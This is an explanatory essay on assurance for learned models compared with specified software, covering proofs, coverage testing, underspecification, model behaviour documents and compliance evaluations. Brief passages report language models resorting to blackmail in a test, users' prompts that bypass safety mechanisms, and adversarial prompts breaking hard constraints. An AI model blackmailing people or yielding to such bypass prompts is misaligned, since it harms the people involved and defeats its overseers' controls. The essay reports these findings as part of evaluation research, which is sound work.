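# Guarantees and explanations for machine-learned systems compared with specified software

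## Written programs, trained models and the kinds of assurance each can have

Specified software, such as a payroll or railway signalling system, follows step-by-step instructions that people or tools wrote to meet a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. The behaviour of a learned system, such as a speech recogniser or an image classifier, comes mainly from its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a mathematical function. Engineers set up the function, and a training procedure chooses the parameter values by fitting them to example data.

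Anyone who relies on a written program or a trained model wants to know how it will behave on untried inputs, and wants an explanation when it goes wrong. Software engineers have spent decades developing ways to meet these needs for written programs, but their methods only partly carry over to learned systems. People cannot always prove properties of code or understand it by reading it, and they can sometimes do one or the other with a network. The popular view that they can do both with code and neither with a network is therefore wrong, as a very small task shows.

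### One task, built twice

Take four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63, repeats allowed, and return the largest. With 64 choices in each of four places there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Nobody would check them by hand, but an ordinary computer can run through them all. In Python the program is six lines:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
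        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list has two parts: the result is a member of the list, and no member exceeds it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the same specification in logical notation. Both parts are necessary, because a program can satisfy either one without reliably finding the largest number. Always returning the first number in the list guarantees only the first part, while always returning 63 guarantees only the second, provided no number in the list can be higher.

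A specification also needs a starting condition. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper by Goodloe, defines a system as functionally correct if, whenever a stated condition holds at the start and the system runs, it stops in a state that meets the requirement. For the program above, the condition is that the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The program crashes on an empty list, but this doesn't violate the specification because an empty list doesn't meet the condition. Real requirements also tend to grow. In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, the computer scientist Paulson (2025) gives the example of sorting, where the output must contain the same items as the input, in order, perhaps with equal items left in their original sequence. Any real system adds limits on memory and time. The two-part specification for the largest of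 four numbers doesn't cover speed.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the same task. These transformers are about as small as transformers get. Each has one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each position in the input counts. The network turns each of the four numbers into a row of 32 values, combines the rows by matrix multiplication and weighting, and produces 64 scores, one for each possible answer. It outputs the answer with the highest score. Its matrices contain 8,320 parameters, all set by training rather than written by a person.

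Training determined the parameters. It starts from arbitrary values and repeats one step many times. Each step takes a batch of lists with known answers, computes the network's scores and the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a single number that grows as the scores depart from the right answers. For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, a common loss is categorical cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Gross and colleagues used batches of 128 random lists and 3,000 steps, for a total of 384,000 lists, under 2.5% of all possible lists. They repeated this from 151 random starting points. Over all possible inputs, the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, or roughly 13,400 wrong lists per network, while the six-line program gets none wrong.

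That accuracy figure is unusual because Gross and colleagues could run every network on every possible list. Nobody can do this for photographs or sentences, so engineers keep some examples out of training and use them as test data to measure performance. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes training data, used to fit the parameters, from testing data, used for an independent evaluation. It also defines "validation data", used to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that training does not fit. This term can be confusing because validation means something else in the rest of engineering.

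### What a proof, a test sample and a service record each establish

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the system and its specification serve the real need. Suppose the four numbers come from temperature sensors and a broken sensor reports 63. The program passes verification because it returns 63, exactly as specified, but it fails validation because the operator learns nothing about the hottest room. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that the software industry mostly uses "verification" to mean testing, while programming researchers use it to mean mathematical proof. The definition of verification above covers both.

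A guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour with stated assumptions and scope. It may be proved for every input in scope, or it may hold with a stated probability.

A proof establishes that a property holds for every input in some set. *Trustworthy AI*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the standard notation M ⊨ P, meaning that the program or model M satisfies the property P. Because almost every program depends on its environment, the formula usually becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E states what the proof assumes about that environment. For the six-line program, E includes a Python interpreter and a processor that work as documented. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the field's best-known proofs, Paulson quotes the project's own list of assumptions: assembly code, boot code, machine interface, hardware, and DMA (the mechanism by which devices reach memory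 directly). More work could remove some of these assumptions, but he argues that the hardware assumption will always remain because any mathematical model of a chip leaves out some physics. Huang and colleagues add the more ordinary risk that the specification itself is wrong or incomplete, in which case the proof is sound but the system still does the wrong thing.

For learned models, *Trustworthy AI* proposes a further entry, D, for assumptions about data, both the data at hand and the data the model will meet later. In the work of Gross and colleagues, D consists of all 16,777,216 lists, each equally likely. Their theorems give a lower bound on average accuracy across D. A proof can therefore have a percentage as its conclusion, and running a network on every list and counting the errors is itself a proof, though a long one. The assumption about D still matters because the copying mechanism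 inside these networks works less cleanly for numbers below about seven. A user whose lists held only small numbers might well see more errors than the average suggests, even though the theorem would still be true.

Testing a sample instead of the full set supports only a statistical claim. An engineer who draws 10,000 lists at random, runs a network on them and finds no error can say with 95% confidence that its error rate over all lists is below about 0.03%. Up to about 5,000 lists could still be wrong, and the test does not identify them. The bound applies only to the population the sample came from. It depends on the sample being random, on nobody having adjusted the model in response to the test, and on use resembling the test. When the inputs met in use differ from those used in training or testing, a difference called distribution shift, the bound may be a poor guide to the errors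 users will experience. Statistical bounds also apply to written programs, but they matter more for learned systems, which often lack a full specification to prove against.

A record of use covers only the inputs the system has received. It lets an operator claim that the system failed a certain number of times in a certain number of hours under particular conditions. To extend that claim to future use, the operator must assume that the system has not changed, that future conditions will be like past ones, and that somebody noticed and recorded the failures. Civil aviation has an exemplary safety record, which Goodloe credits to analysis, design and development practices that grew out of years of experience. That record results from hazard analysis, redundancy, testing and licensed crews working together, so it is hard to tell how much any one piece of software contributed. The record still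 sets a standard for new technology, because the public, Goodloe observes, will not accept a lower level of safety than it has come to expect.

Engineers freely combine these grounds for assurance. Paulson would prove that sorting code returns the right items in the right order and leave its real-time performance to testing. He says that once code has a proof, testing serves to check the mathematical model of the world that the proof relies on.

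### Three questions that people call explanation

The program returns 52 when given the list 7, 52, 19, 30. Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know why it returned 52, how it works in general, or why its author built it that way.

For the program, all three answers are short. On this list, `best` started at 7, changed to 52, and stayed there because no later number was larger. In general, the program keeps the largest number so far. `best` starts from the first number rather than zero so that the code would still work if someone later allowed negative numbers. A reader can get the answers to "why this output" and "how in general" from the code. Only the programmer knows the reason for the design, unless they were careful enough to record it in a comment or requirements document.

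For the transformer, these questions have separate answers. A record of every multiplication that led to the highest score fully and accurately explains why it returned 52, but is close to useless to a human reader. Finding out how it works in general took research. Gross and colleagues report that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copies whichever number has the most weight. This description is approximate and has exceptions among the small numbers. Why it was built that way can be explained in part, since the researchers used lists of four because that was the longest length for which they could feasibly check every input. But no one can give a design reason for the value of a particular parameter, because no one chose it.

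Goodloe instead divides the subject by audience, with recordings for accident investigators, internal detail for developers who are debugging, and plain language for users. To illustrate the last, he describes a passenger whose autonomous car suddenly changes lanes several times and leaves the highway. The car may have detected a pothole and then received news of an accident ahead, or it may be malfunctioning. A general description of how the car plans routes would not tell the passenger which. Even a true explanation can leave open how the system will behave on the next input. Goodloe doubts that the recordings improve the assurance process and finds it unclear whether debugging detail does, though both are useful.

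### Exact networks and unproved programs

Once a neural network has been trained, its parameters are fixed numbers and the arithmetic on them is ordinary arithmetic. Bollig notes that a trained network follows a precise sequence of instructions and is in principle open to formal verification. Some systems, including chatbots, pick their output partly at random, but even then the computation fixes the odds. *Trustworthy AI* calls learned models inherently probabilistic, and Goodloe writes that a model's response to new inputs is not precisely defined. These descriptions fit the uncertain world the inputs come from, and the scores, which often stand for probabilities, better than they fit the computation. There is usually no statement, however, of what the response *should* be.

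He gives two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three internal units and one output. The internal units compute weighted sums and replace any negative result with zero. In one network every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which a line of algebra shows to be exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −0.1, which are more like those that training produces. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs are close to the maximum, but for 63 and 0 it returns 68.0, which is off by five. The second network is as exactly defined as the first, so anyone can determine by calculation whether it computes the maximum accurately, which the first three trials could not show. The main obstacle is scale, since practical networks can have millions of parameters or far more.

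Written software does not normally come with a proof. Gross and colleagues remark in passing that very few large software projects have ever been verified. Huang and colleagues searched the literature and widely circulated a questionnaire to find systems with both a mechanically checked proof and evidence of actual use. They found 65 candidates, and their survey covers a little over 30. The survey is not exhaustive, and companies often publish nothing about such work, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, verified systems would be a tiny fraction of the software in use. A listed system may also have proofs for only some aspects of its behaviour, as with Quark, a web browser whose proofs concern security.

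Even safety-critical programs can enter service without formal verification. One case in the survey is the emergency component of a control system for a Dutch road tunnel. The developers had designed it with domain experts, reviewed the code and run unit tests, and the tunnel was already in service when researchers built a formal model of the software. They found that a rare combination of timing and events could cause a deadlock, in which parts of the program wait for one another forever. Until then, confidence in the software had rested on testing, review and use, much as confidence in a learned system does. However, the developers had written down the intended behaviour in enough detail for somebody to check the code against it later.

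Few products are purely written or purely trained. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers runs on written libraries for matrix arithmetic, and a written instruction picks out its highest score. *Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a self-driving car with a learned vision model as one component. An engineer may try to prove something about the car in traffic, about the vision model alone, or about both. The property worth proving may belong to an untrained part. Goodloe's example is an autopilot with learned components and a rule that the aircraft must stay inside a defined boundary. Written software can check the aircraft's position against the boundary throughout the flight, but no comparable check could confirm that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird.

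## What takes the place of a specification when a system is learned

Conventional development turns a need into code in steps, each of which must satisfy the one before. *Requirements Engineering Retrospectives on Machine Learning Learners and Verification* (Scott, 2023) gives the usual order: the requirement defines what the client needs, the specification puts it in technical terms, the design sets the structure, and programmers then write the code. Suppose a building manager needs to know the temperature of the hottest of four rooms. The specification is to find a member of the list that no other member exceeds, the design is a single pass that keeps the largest number so far, and the code is the six-line program.

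An engineer can trace each line back to its purpose. `best` only receives values from the list, which guarantees the first part of the specification, and the comparison inside the loop guarantees the second. The engineer can also trace from a changed requirement to the code. If the manager decides that a reading of 63 means a broken sensor, the engineer can find the line to change and the tests to repeat.

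Developing a learned system starts from the same need, but the middle steps differ. In Scott's version, developers specify success metrics and data needs, then choose an architecture, loss function and training method as their design. Instead of coding, they gather data and train. Each of these choices partly specifies the system's behaviour. The examples fix the right answer for particular inputs and leave the rest open. The loss function determines how heavily each error is penalised, sometimes in ways the client would not choose. Categorical cross-entropy, for instance, depends only on the probability given to the right answer, so when the maximum is 52, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to 51 or to 3. The architecture limits the possible outputs, so a network with 64 output scores, for the numbers 0 to 63, can never answer 64.

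None of the transformer's parameters corresponds to a clause of the specification. To make it ignore readings of 63, researchers would relabel the examples and train again, and every parameter might change. Engineers call this "Change Anything Change Everything". The transformer is still an easy case, because its training answers came from a written specification. For photographs, people supply the labels, usually without a complete rule to follow.

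### What the learned route leaves out

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, of the car-parts manufacturer DENSO, studied machine learning for automated driving in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019). They concluded that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

The requirements are missing because developers usually split whatever data they have into training and test sets. The two sets resemble each other, but nobody has stated how either relates to the roads where the car will drive. The design specification is missing because engineers cannot write down millions of parameter values in advance. The model lacks interpretability in that engineers can observe every internal value without understanding what it contributes. Kuwajima and colleagues use "lack of robustness" to mean that a slight change to the input,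 sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change the output drastically.

Their remedy is to treat test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. Developers would decide what the test set must contain before collecting it. In their example, 40% of the images show fine weather by day, 30% fine weather by night, 20% rain by day and 10% rain by night, and each condition has its own accuracy targets. On a fine day the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles; on a fine night, 85% of each. This gives the developer and the customer something definite to agree on, but the targets are still averages. The model may miss one pedestrian in ten on a fine day, with no limit on which ones, and whoever labels the images decides what counts as a pedestrian.

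Kuwajima and colleagues also assessed whether each missing element would make any of the 366 basic measurements in SQuaRE, an international family of software quality standards, impossible or unreliable. They judged that it would in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations of element and measurement. Much of ordinary software quality, such as response time, can therefore still be measured. But the 20 include the number of incorrect functions, which nobody can count without a definition of correct. The total also depends on the researchers' own judgement, and parts of the assessment are now out of date. They found no effect on any security measure, whereas Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe users writing prompts that bypass language models' safety mechanisms.

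### Why "detect pedestrians" resists definition

A formal proof concerns a system, its environment and a property. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning complicates all three. An engineer may be unable to list the features of rush-hour traffic that matter. If the environment model allows every conceivable behaviour by other drivers, the verifier reports so many unrealistic crashes that its output is useless. The system itself may keep changing as it learns. Seshia and colleagues add that proof tools need to handle larger systems and questions of degree, and that engineers lack a way to design learned systems to be correct from the start. The most relevant challenge here is formal specification, which they illustrate with a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

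That example raises two difficulties. The first is deciding who counts as a pedestrian. A person with an umbrella does, but people might disagree about a cyclist wheeling a bicycle, a child in a pushchair or a road worker half inside a manhole. A committee could settle such cases one by one. The second, harder difficulty is that the module's input is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, so a formal specification would have to state which of the possible grids show a pedestrian. Writing that statement in a form that a computer can evaluate would amount to writing the detector.

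The definition would also be missing for a detector made of hand-written rules, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. Developers turned to learning for such tasks largely because nobody could write the rules.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead. "Keep at least a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state precisely and mentions no learned component. It is also a better requirement, because passengers care about collisions, not labels. The car must still locate objects accurately, so any proof that it keeps its distance has to assume a limit on the errors of its sensors and learned model. The method also shows which perception errors matter: mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may be harmless, but failing to detect the person is not.

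### Properties that can still be written down

An engineer who cannot define "pedestrian" can still state some requirements that any acceptable pedestrian detector must meet. In the table, *f*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*.

| Property | Exact statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If no entry of *x*′ is lower than the matching entry of *x*, then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) | A higher reading from one sensor never lowers the reported maximum |
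| Safe output range | *a* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *b* for every permitted *x* | A steering command never exceeds a set angle |
| Local robustness | *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance ε of a given *x* | A slight change in brightness leaves the label unchanged |
| Agreement with a reference table | *f*(*x*) is within δ of the listed value for every *x* in the table | A network reproduces a table of approved manoeuvres |

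Scott points out that such properties are easiest to find when each input has a fixed meaning, such as income or altitude. For pixels, there are few such properties beyond local robustness, and he calls the search for other general requirements very difficult. Reference tables exist for problems that engineers have already solved by slower means. In the best-known case, researchers trained networks to replace the large table of advisories behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table defines the correct output only at its own entries, not at the points between them.

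Tools can prove some of these properties for trained networks, but a system that meets a partial specification may still be useless. A program that returns 63 for every list is monotonic, stays in range and is perfectly robust. Local robustness can even be undesirable. In the list 7, 52, 19, 30, changing 52 to 53 should change the answer, so the correct six-line program fails the property at a distance of one. Robustness suits photographs because a tiny change to the pixels rarely turns a pedestrian into something else. Even there, it only preserves the answer the model already gives, which may be wrong, such as labelling a pedestrian a lamp post.

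### Equal scores and different behaviour

When a system is learned from examples instead of built to a specification, many different functions fit the examples equally well. A table that memorised the transformer's training lists and returned 0 for all others would get every training example right. Held-out test data would quickly show that the table fails, but could miss a narrower fault. A network could be wrong on all 2,401 lists that contain only numbers below seven and right on every other list. It would be wrong every time for a user whose readings were always below seven, yet its overall accuracy would be about 99.99%, and a random test of 10,000 lists would have nearly one chance in four of including none of the lists it gets wrong.

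Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions of the images. Networks that screen retinal photographs for disease showed a similar pattern on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data. Nothing in the training procedure favoured the models that did well under these new conditions, so a developer who trained and shipped a single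 model would get one of them only by chance.

The experiments predate current language models, but the problem has persisted. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on prompts very similar to those of a test in which models had resorted to blackmail. This training significantly reduced the blackmail rate, but the model did no better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training on documents about the company's principles, and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, did improve behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Although this is a company's account of its own models, it is hard to read a low score on the original test as evidence of a general disposition when training on similar prompts could produce it.

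### Behaviour documents for language models

Reference tables and safe ranges help little with a system that converses about anything. Some developers have instead published long documents in ordinary language describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it last revised on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models.

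The Model Spec combines hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, with defaults that they can. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which prevails. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the January 2026 version moved towards reasoning from principles while keeping some absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank candidate responses.

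Training of this kind only approximates the document. A compiler translates every line of a program, whereas a sentence in a constitution influences some of the examples and rankings that shift the parameters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully match its text. Training can lag behind revisions, it can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This is another case of underspecification. When training has taught something that contradicts the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and corrects either the behaviour or the document.

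Several groups have measured the remaining gap between models' behavior and their companies' documents, and their figures differ widely. For *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in three companies' documents and used each company's own model to grade its answers. Anthropic's models satisfied the statements 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Anthropic document was an earlier constitution from 2023, and Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models, so the 64% may measure compliance with rules the models were not meant to follow.

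*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts covering all the text-only parts of the Spec. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, and most prompts were simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores weight all prompts equally, regardless of how important or common such cases are.

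Harder tests find more violations. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested only the rules that the Model Spec words as hard constraints, using half plain and half adversarial prompts. GPT-5.5 broke those constraints 31.7% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%, while two Claude models, which Anthropic had no reason to train on OpenAI's document, broke them 22% and 23% of the time. These rates are probably too high, because extracting each rule from the text tended to strip its qualifications and the researchers left out rules about prohibited content, which models obey most reliably. The rates also depend on the grader. On a related measure, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35% with the main grader and 22.5% and 42.5% with two others. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is safer to use this work to compare models than to quote a compliance rate from it.

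Graders disagree partly because the documents are open to interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated hundreds of thousands of requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Three leading models, each given the complete Model Spec, judged whether OpenAI's models had complied with it. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. For these deliberately difficult requests, the Model Spec often isn't precise enough to serve as a specification.

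Zhang and colleagues also found cases where five OpenAI models gave very different answers and all passed. All five failed in 1.1% of random scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers take joint failure as a sign of a fault in the document, and when they read such cases they found principles that contradict each other. Similar training could also have given all five models the same fault, so the percentages alone do not show whether the document or the training caused the failures.

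Sometimes the wording is clearly the problem. One Model Spec statement that Ahmed and colleagues tested required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. Graders therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though a person beside someone in cardiac arrest needs that explanation. Chan argues that if developers publish compliance figures, pressure to show good results could lead them to make their documents vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve.

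### When the specification itself is wrong

Written software can meet its specification and still kill people. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

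The official investigations found fault with the requirements and the assumptions behind them more than with the code. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time and to activate again after the pilots had countered it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidelines but were incorrect. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported the same year that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation had not reproduced a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the many simultaneous alarms that the accident crews did. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives cited the crashes of two aircraft that complied with the rules, less than five months apart, as evidence that the regulatory system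 was flawed.

The Boeing 737 MAX also had an ordinary software defect. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software provided it only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017 by comparing the software with the requirement. Comparing MCAS with its requirement could not have exposed its fault, because the requirement itself needed to change. The requirement was also at fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose software applied an unlawful method of calculating welfare debts.

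A written specification did help afterwards, because investigators could identify which decisions had failed and Boeing could reverse them one by one. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. In a learned system, a mistaken assumption may exist only as a pattern across thousands of labels, with no written statement that investigators could find or engineers could correct.

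## Testing and proving programs against a specification

Developers can rarely test a program on every input, so they need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. One common measure is structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts the lines executed, and branch coverage also measures whether each decision, such as the condition after an `if`, has come out both true and false.

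The single list 7, 52, 19, 30 gives the six-line program for the largest number full coverage of both kinds, because the comparison is true for 52 and false for 19 and 30. Suppose the programmer had typed `if n != best` instead of `if n > best`. The faulty program replaces `best` whenever the next number differs from it, so it always returns the last number in the list. With the list 7, 7, 19, 52, it executes every line, makes the comparison both true and false, and returns the correct answer, 52. A tester who stopped there would have full coverage of a program that is wrong on about three-quarters of lists.

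Goodloe explains that civil aviation's DO-178C guidelines are stricter: the most critical software must be tested for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision here is the whole test after the `if`, and its conditions are the separate parts of that test. Suppose an alarm should sound when the hottest reading is above 50 and the sensor is working, but a programmer writes "or" instead of "and".

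| Above 50? | Sensor working? | Correct code ("and") | Faulty code ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Yes | No | Silent | Alarm |
| No | Yes | Silent | Alarm |
| No | No | Silent | Silent |

Across the first and last rows, each condition and the decision as a whole are true once and false once. These two tests still miss the fault, because both versions of the code give the same results on them. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays fixed. For the correct code, the first two rows show this for the sensor, and the first and third rows show it for the temperature. Running those three tests on the faulty code exposes the error. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

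The three tests could still miss a wrong threshold. If the tester uses readings of 63 and 20, the results are the same whether the programmer typed 50 or 40. The tests also can't reveal a missing feature, such as a warning for a broken sensor, because coverage measures only code that exists. Even the faulty `!=` program satisfies MC/DC on the list 7, 7, 19, 52, since its one condition is the whole decision.

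Coverage is even less informative for a neural network. The transformer performs the same matrix multiplications on every list, so one list executes all its code. A common substitute is to choose inputs that activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

### A proof for lists of any length

A proof can rule out faults that testing can miss. For a program with a loop, the proof usually depends on a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches a given point in the loop. The invariant for the six-line program is that the current value of `best` is one of the first *i* items and none of them exceeds it.

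Before the loop starts, the program has looked at one item and set *m* to it, so the invariant holds for *i* = 1. Assume that it holds for some *i*, and let *n* be the next item. If *n* is greater than *m*, the program sets *m* to *n*. The new value is in the list and exceeds the old *m*, which was at least as large as every earlier item. Otherwise, the program leaves *m* unchanged, and *m* is still in the list and at least as large as every item so far. Either way, the invariant now holds for *i* + 1. The loop must end, because the list is finite and each pass looks at one new item. When it ends, the program has looked at every item, so *m* is the largest in the list.

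The argument fails for the faulty program because that program replaces *m* even when *n* is smaller, and *m* is then no longer the largest value.

The proof doesn't use the numbers four or 63, so it covers non-empty lists of whole numbers of any length. Running the program on all 16,777,216 possible inputs would cover only lists of four. The proof assumes that any two items can be compared, which isn't true of Python's special value "not a number", the result of calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Every greater-than comparison with this value is false, so if it comes first in the list, the program returns it whatever the other items are.

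The invariant was easy to find here. In larger programs, finding the right one is often the hardest part, and developers seldom write invariants down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked a language model, Claude Mythos 5, to find 21 known bugs in open-source software by attempting informal correctness proofs. In that experiment, an "invariant" was any rule the software should obey, not just a rule about a loop. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the invariants from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the invariant that each bug broke. Supplying the invariant narrows the search a great deal, but the difference suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to prove.

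### Tools that search for a proof or a counterexample

A model checker needs less help from a person. It explores every state that a model of the system can reach, so it is good at finding rare timing faults like the deadlock in the Dutch tunnel software. If it finds a state that violates the property, it reports the steps that lead there. Its main limitation is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, so engineers often have to simplify the model, and the result then depends on what they left out.

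Abstract interpretation avoids listing the states by working with approximations that include every possible behaviour. One simple version tracks only the range of each variable. If every item in the list lies between 0 and 63, then `best` starts in that range and stays there, because the program only copies items into `best`. This proves that the output is in range for all 16,777,216 inputs at once, but not that it is the largest item, because the ranges don't show which item is bigger.

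Such an analysis can also raise false alarms. Given a number *x* between 0 and 63, a tool that tracks only ranges calculates that *x* − *x* lies between −63 and 63, although the answer is always 0. It may then warn of an impossible negative result. Such a tool can still be a sound verifier, meaning one that never reports a false property as proved. It is not a complete verifier, which would settle every question of the kind it accepts, given enough time.

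Programmers can make mistakes when they implement a sound method. Linux uses range analysis, among other techniques, to check small programs, called eBPF programs, before running them inside the operating system. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a previously undisclosed bug in that checker.

### What the seL4 and CompCert proofs cover

Two projects from the 2000s showed that people could prove substantial properties of practical software. Both used a proof assistant, a program that lets people write proofs in a formal language and checks each step with a small core component called the kernel.

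seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its proof in 2009, for about 8,700 lines of C. They proved that everything the C code can do is something the specification allows. It follows that the code never crashes or reads memory through an invalid pointer, provided the assumptions about hardware, boot code and assembly code hold. The work also exposed well over a hundred faults in the C code that earlier testing had missed. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled code on some processors and to security properties, such as keeping one program from reading another's data. They do not cover the applications that run on seL4.

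CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into instructions for a processor. Its main theorem is that the translated program behaves only in ways that the original program allows. The theorem applies only when C's rules define what the original program does, so it guarantees nothing about a program that reads past the end of an array. The proof also assumes that its mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor are right, and it covers the translation only as far as assembly code, not the separate tools that turn assembly code into a finished file. CompCert doesn't remove the programmer's own errors, so it would faithfully translate the `!=` version of the largest-number program.

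The seL4 verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). For seL4, that is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. It has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof, or 75 for each line of C, although that total includes separate proofs for two types of processor. The proof grew fastest when the developers added optimisations to speed up the engine's output.

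### Where the bugs in verified systems lay

Independent testing has shown both successes and failures of verified software. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. The few bugs they found in the verified compiler CompCert were all outside the verified translation steps, and they found no wrong translation in the verified part after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had such errors in the corresponding part.

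Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) did something similar for distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and users. In Verdi, for instance, faulty message encoding let a client insert extra commands. Three more were in the specifications. The last two were in the verification tools, and one of these bugs could make a crash of the prover count as a successful proof. The researchers looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

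These results show that the boundary between verified and unverified code is a good place to look for bugs, though verified code may also contain bugs that testers missed. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

lean-zip is a file-compression program that AI agents proved correct. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted test found two bugs after 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. Such bugs can still crash a user's program, so the fraction of a product that a proof covers matters as much as the proof itself.

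### Fuzz tests turned into proofs

Until recently, most software projects did without proofs because they took person-years of work. Language models have quickly changed this. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the researchers named on Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), also led the study of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers.

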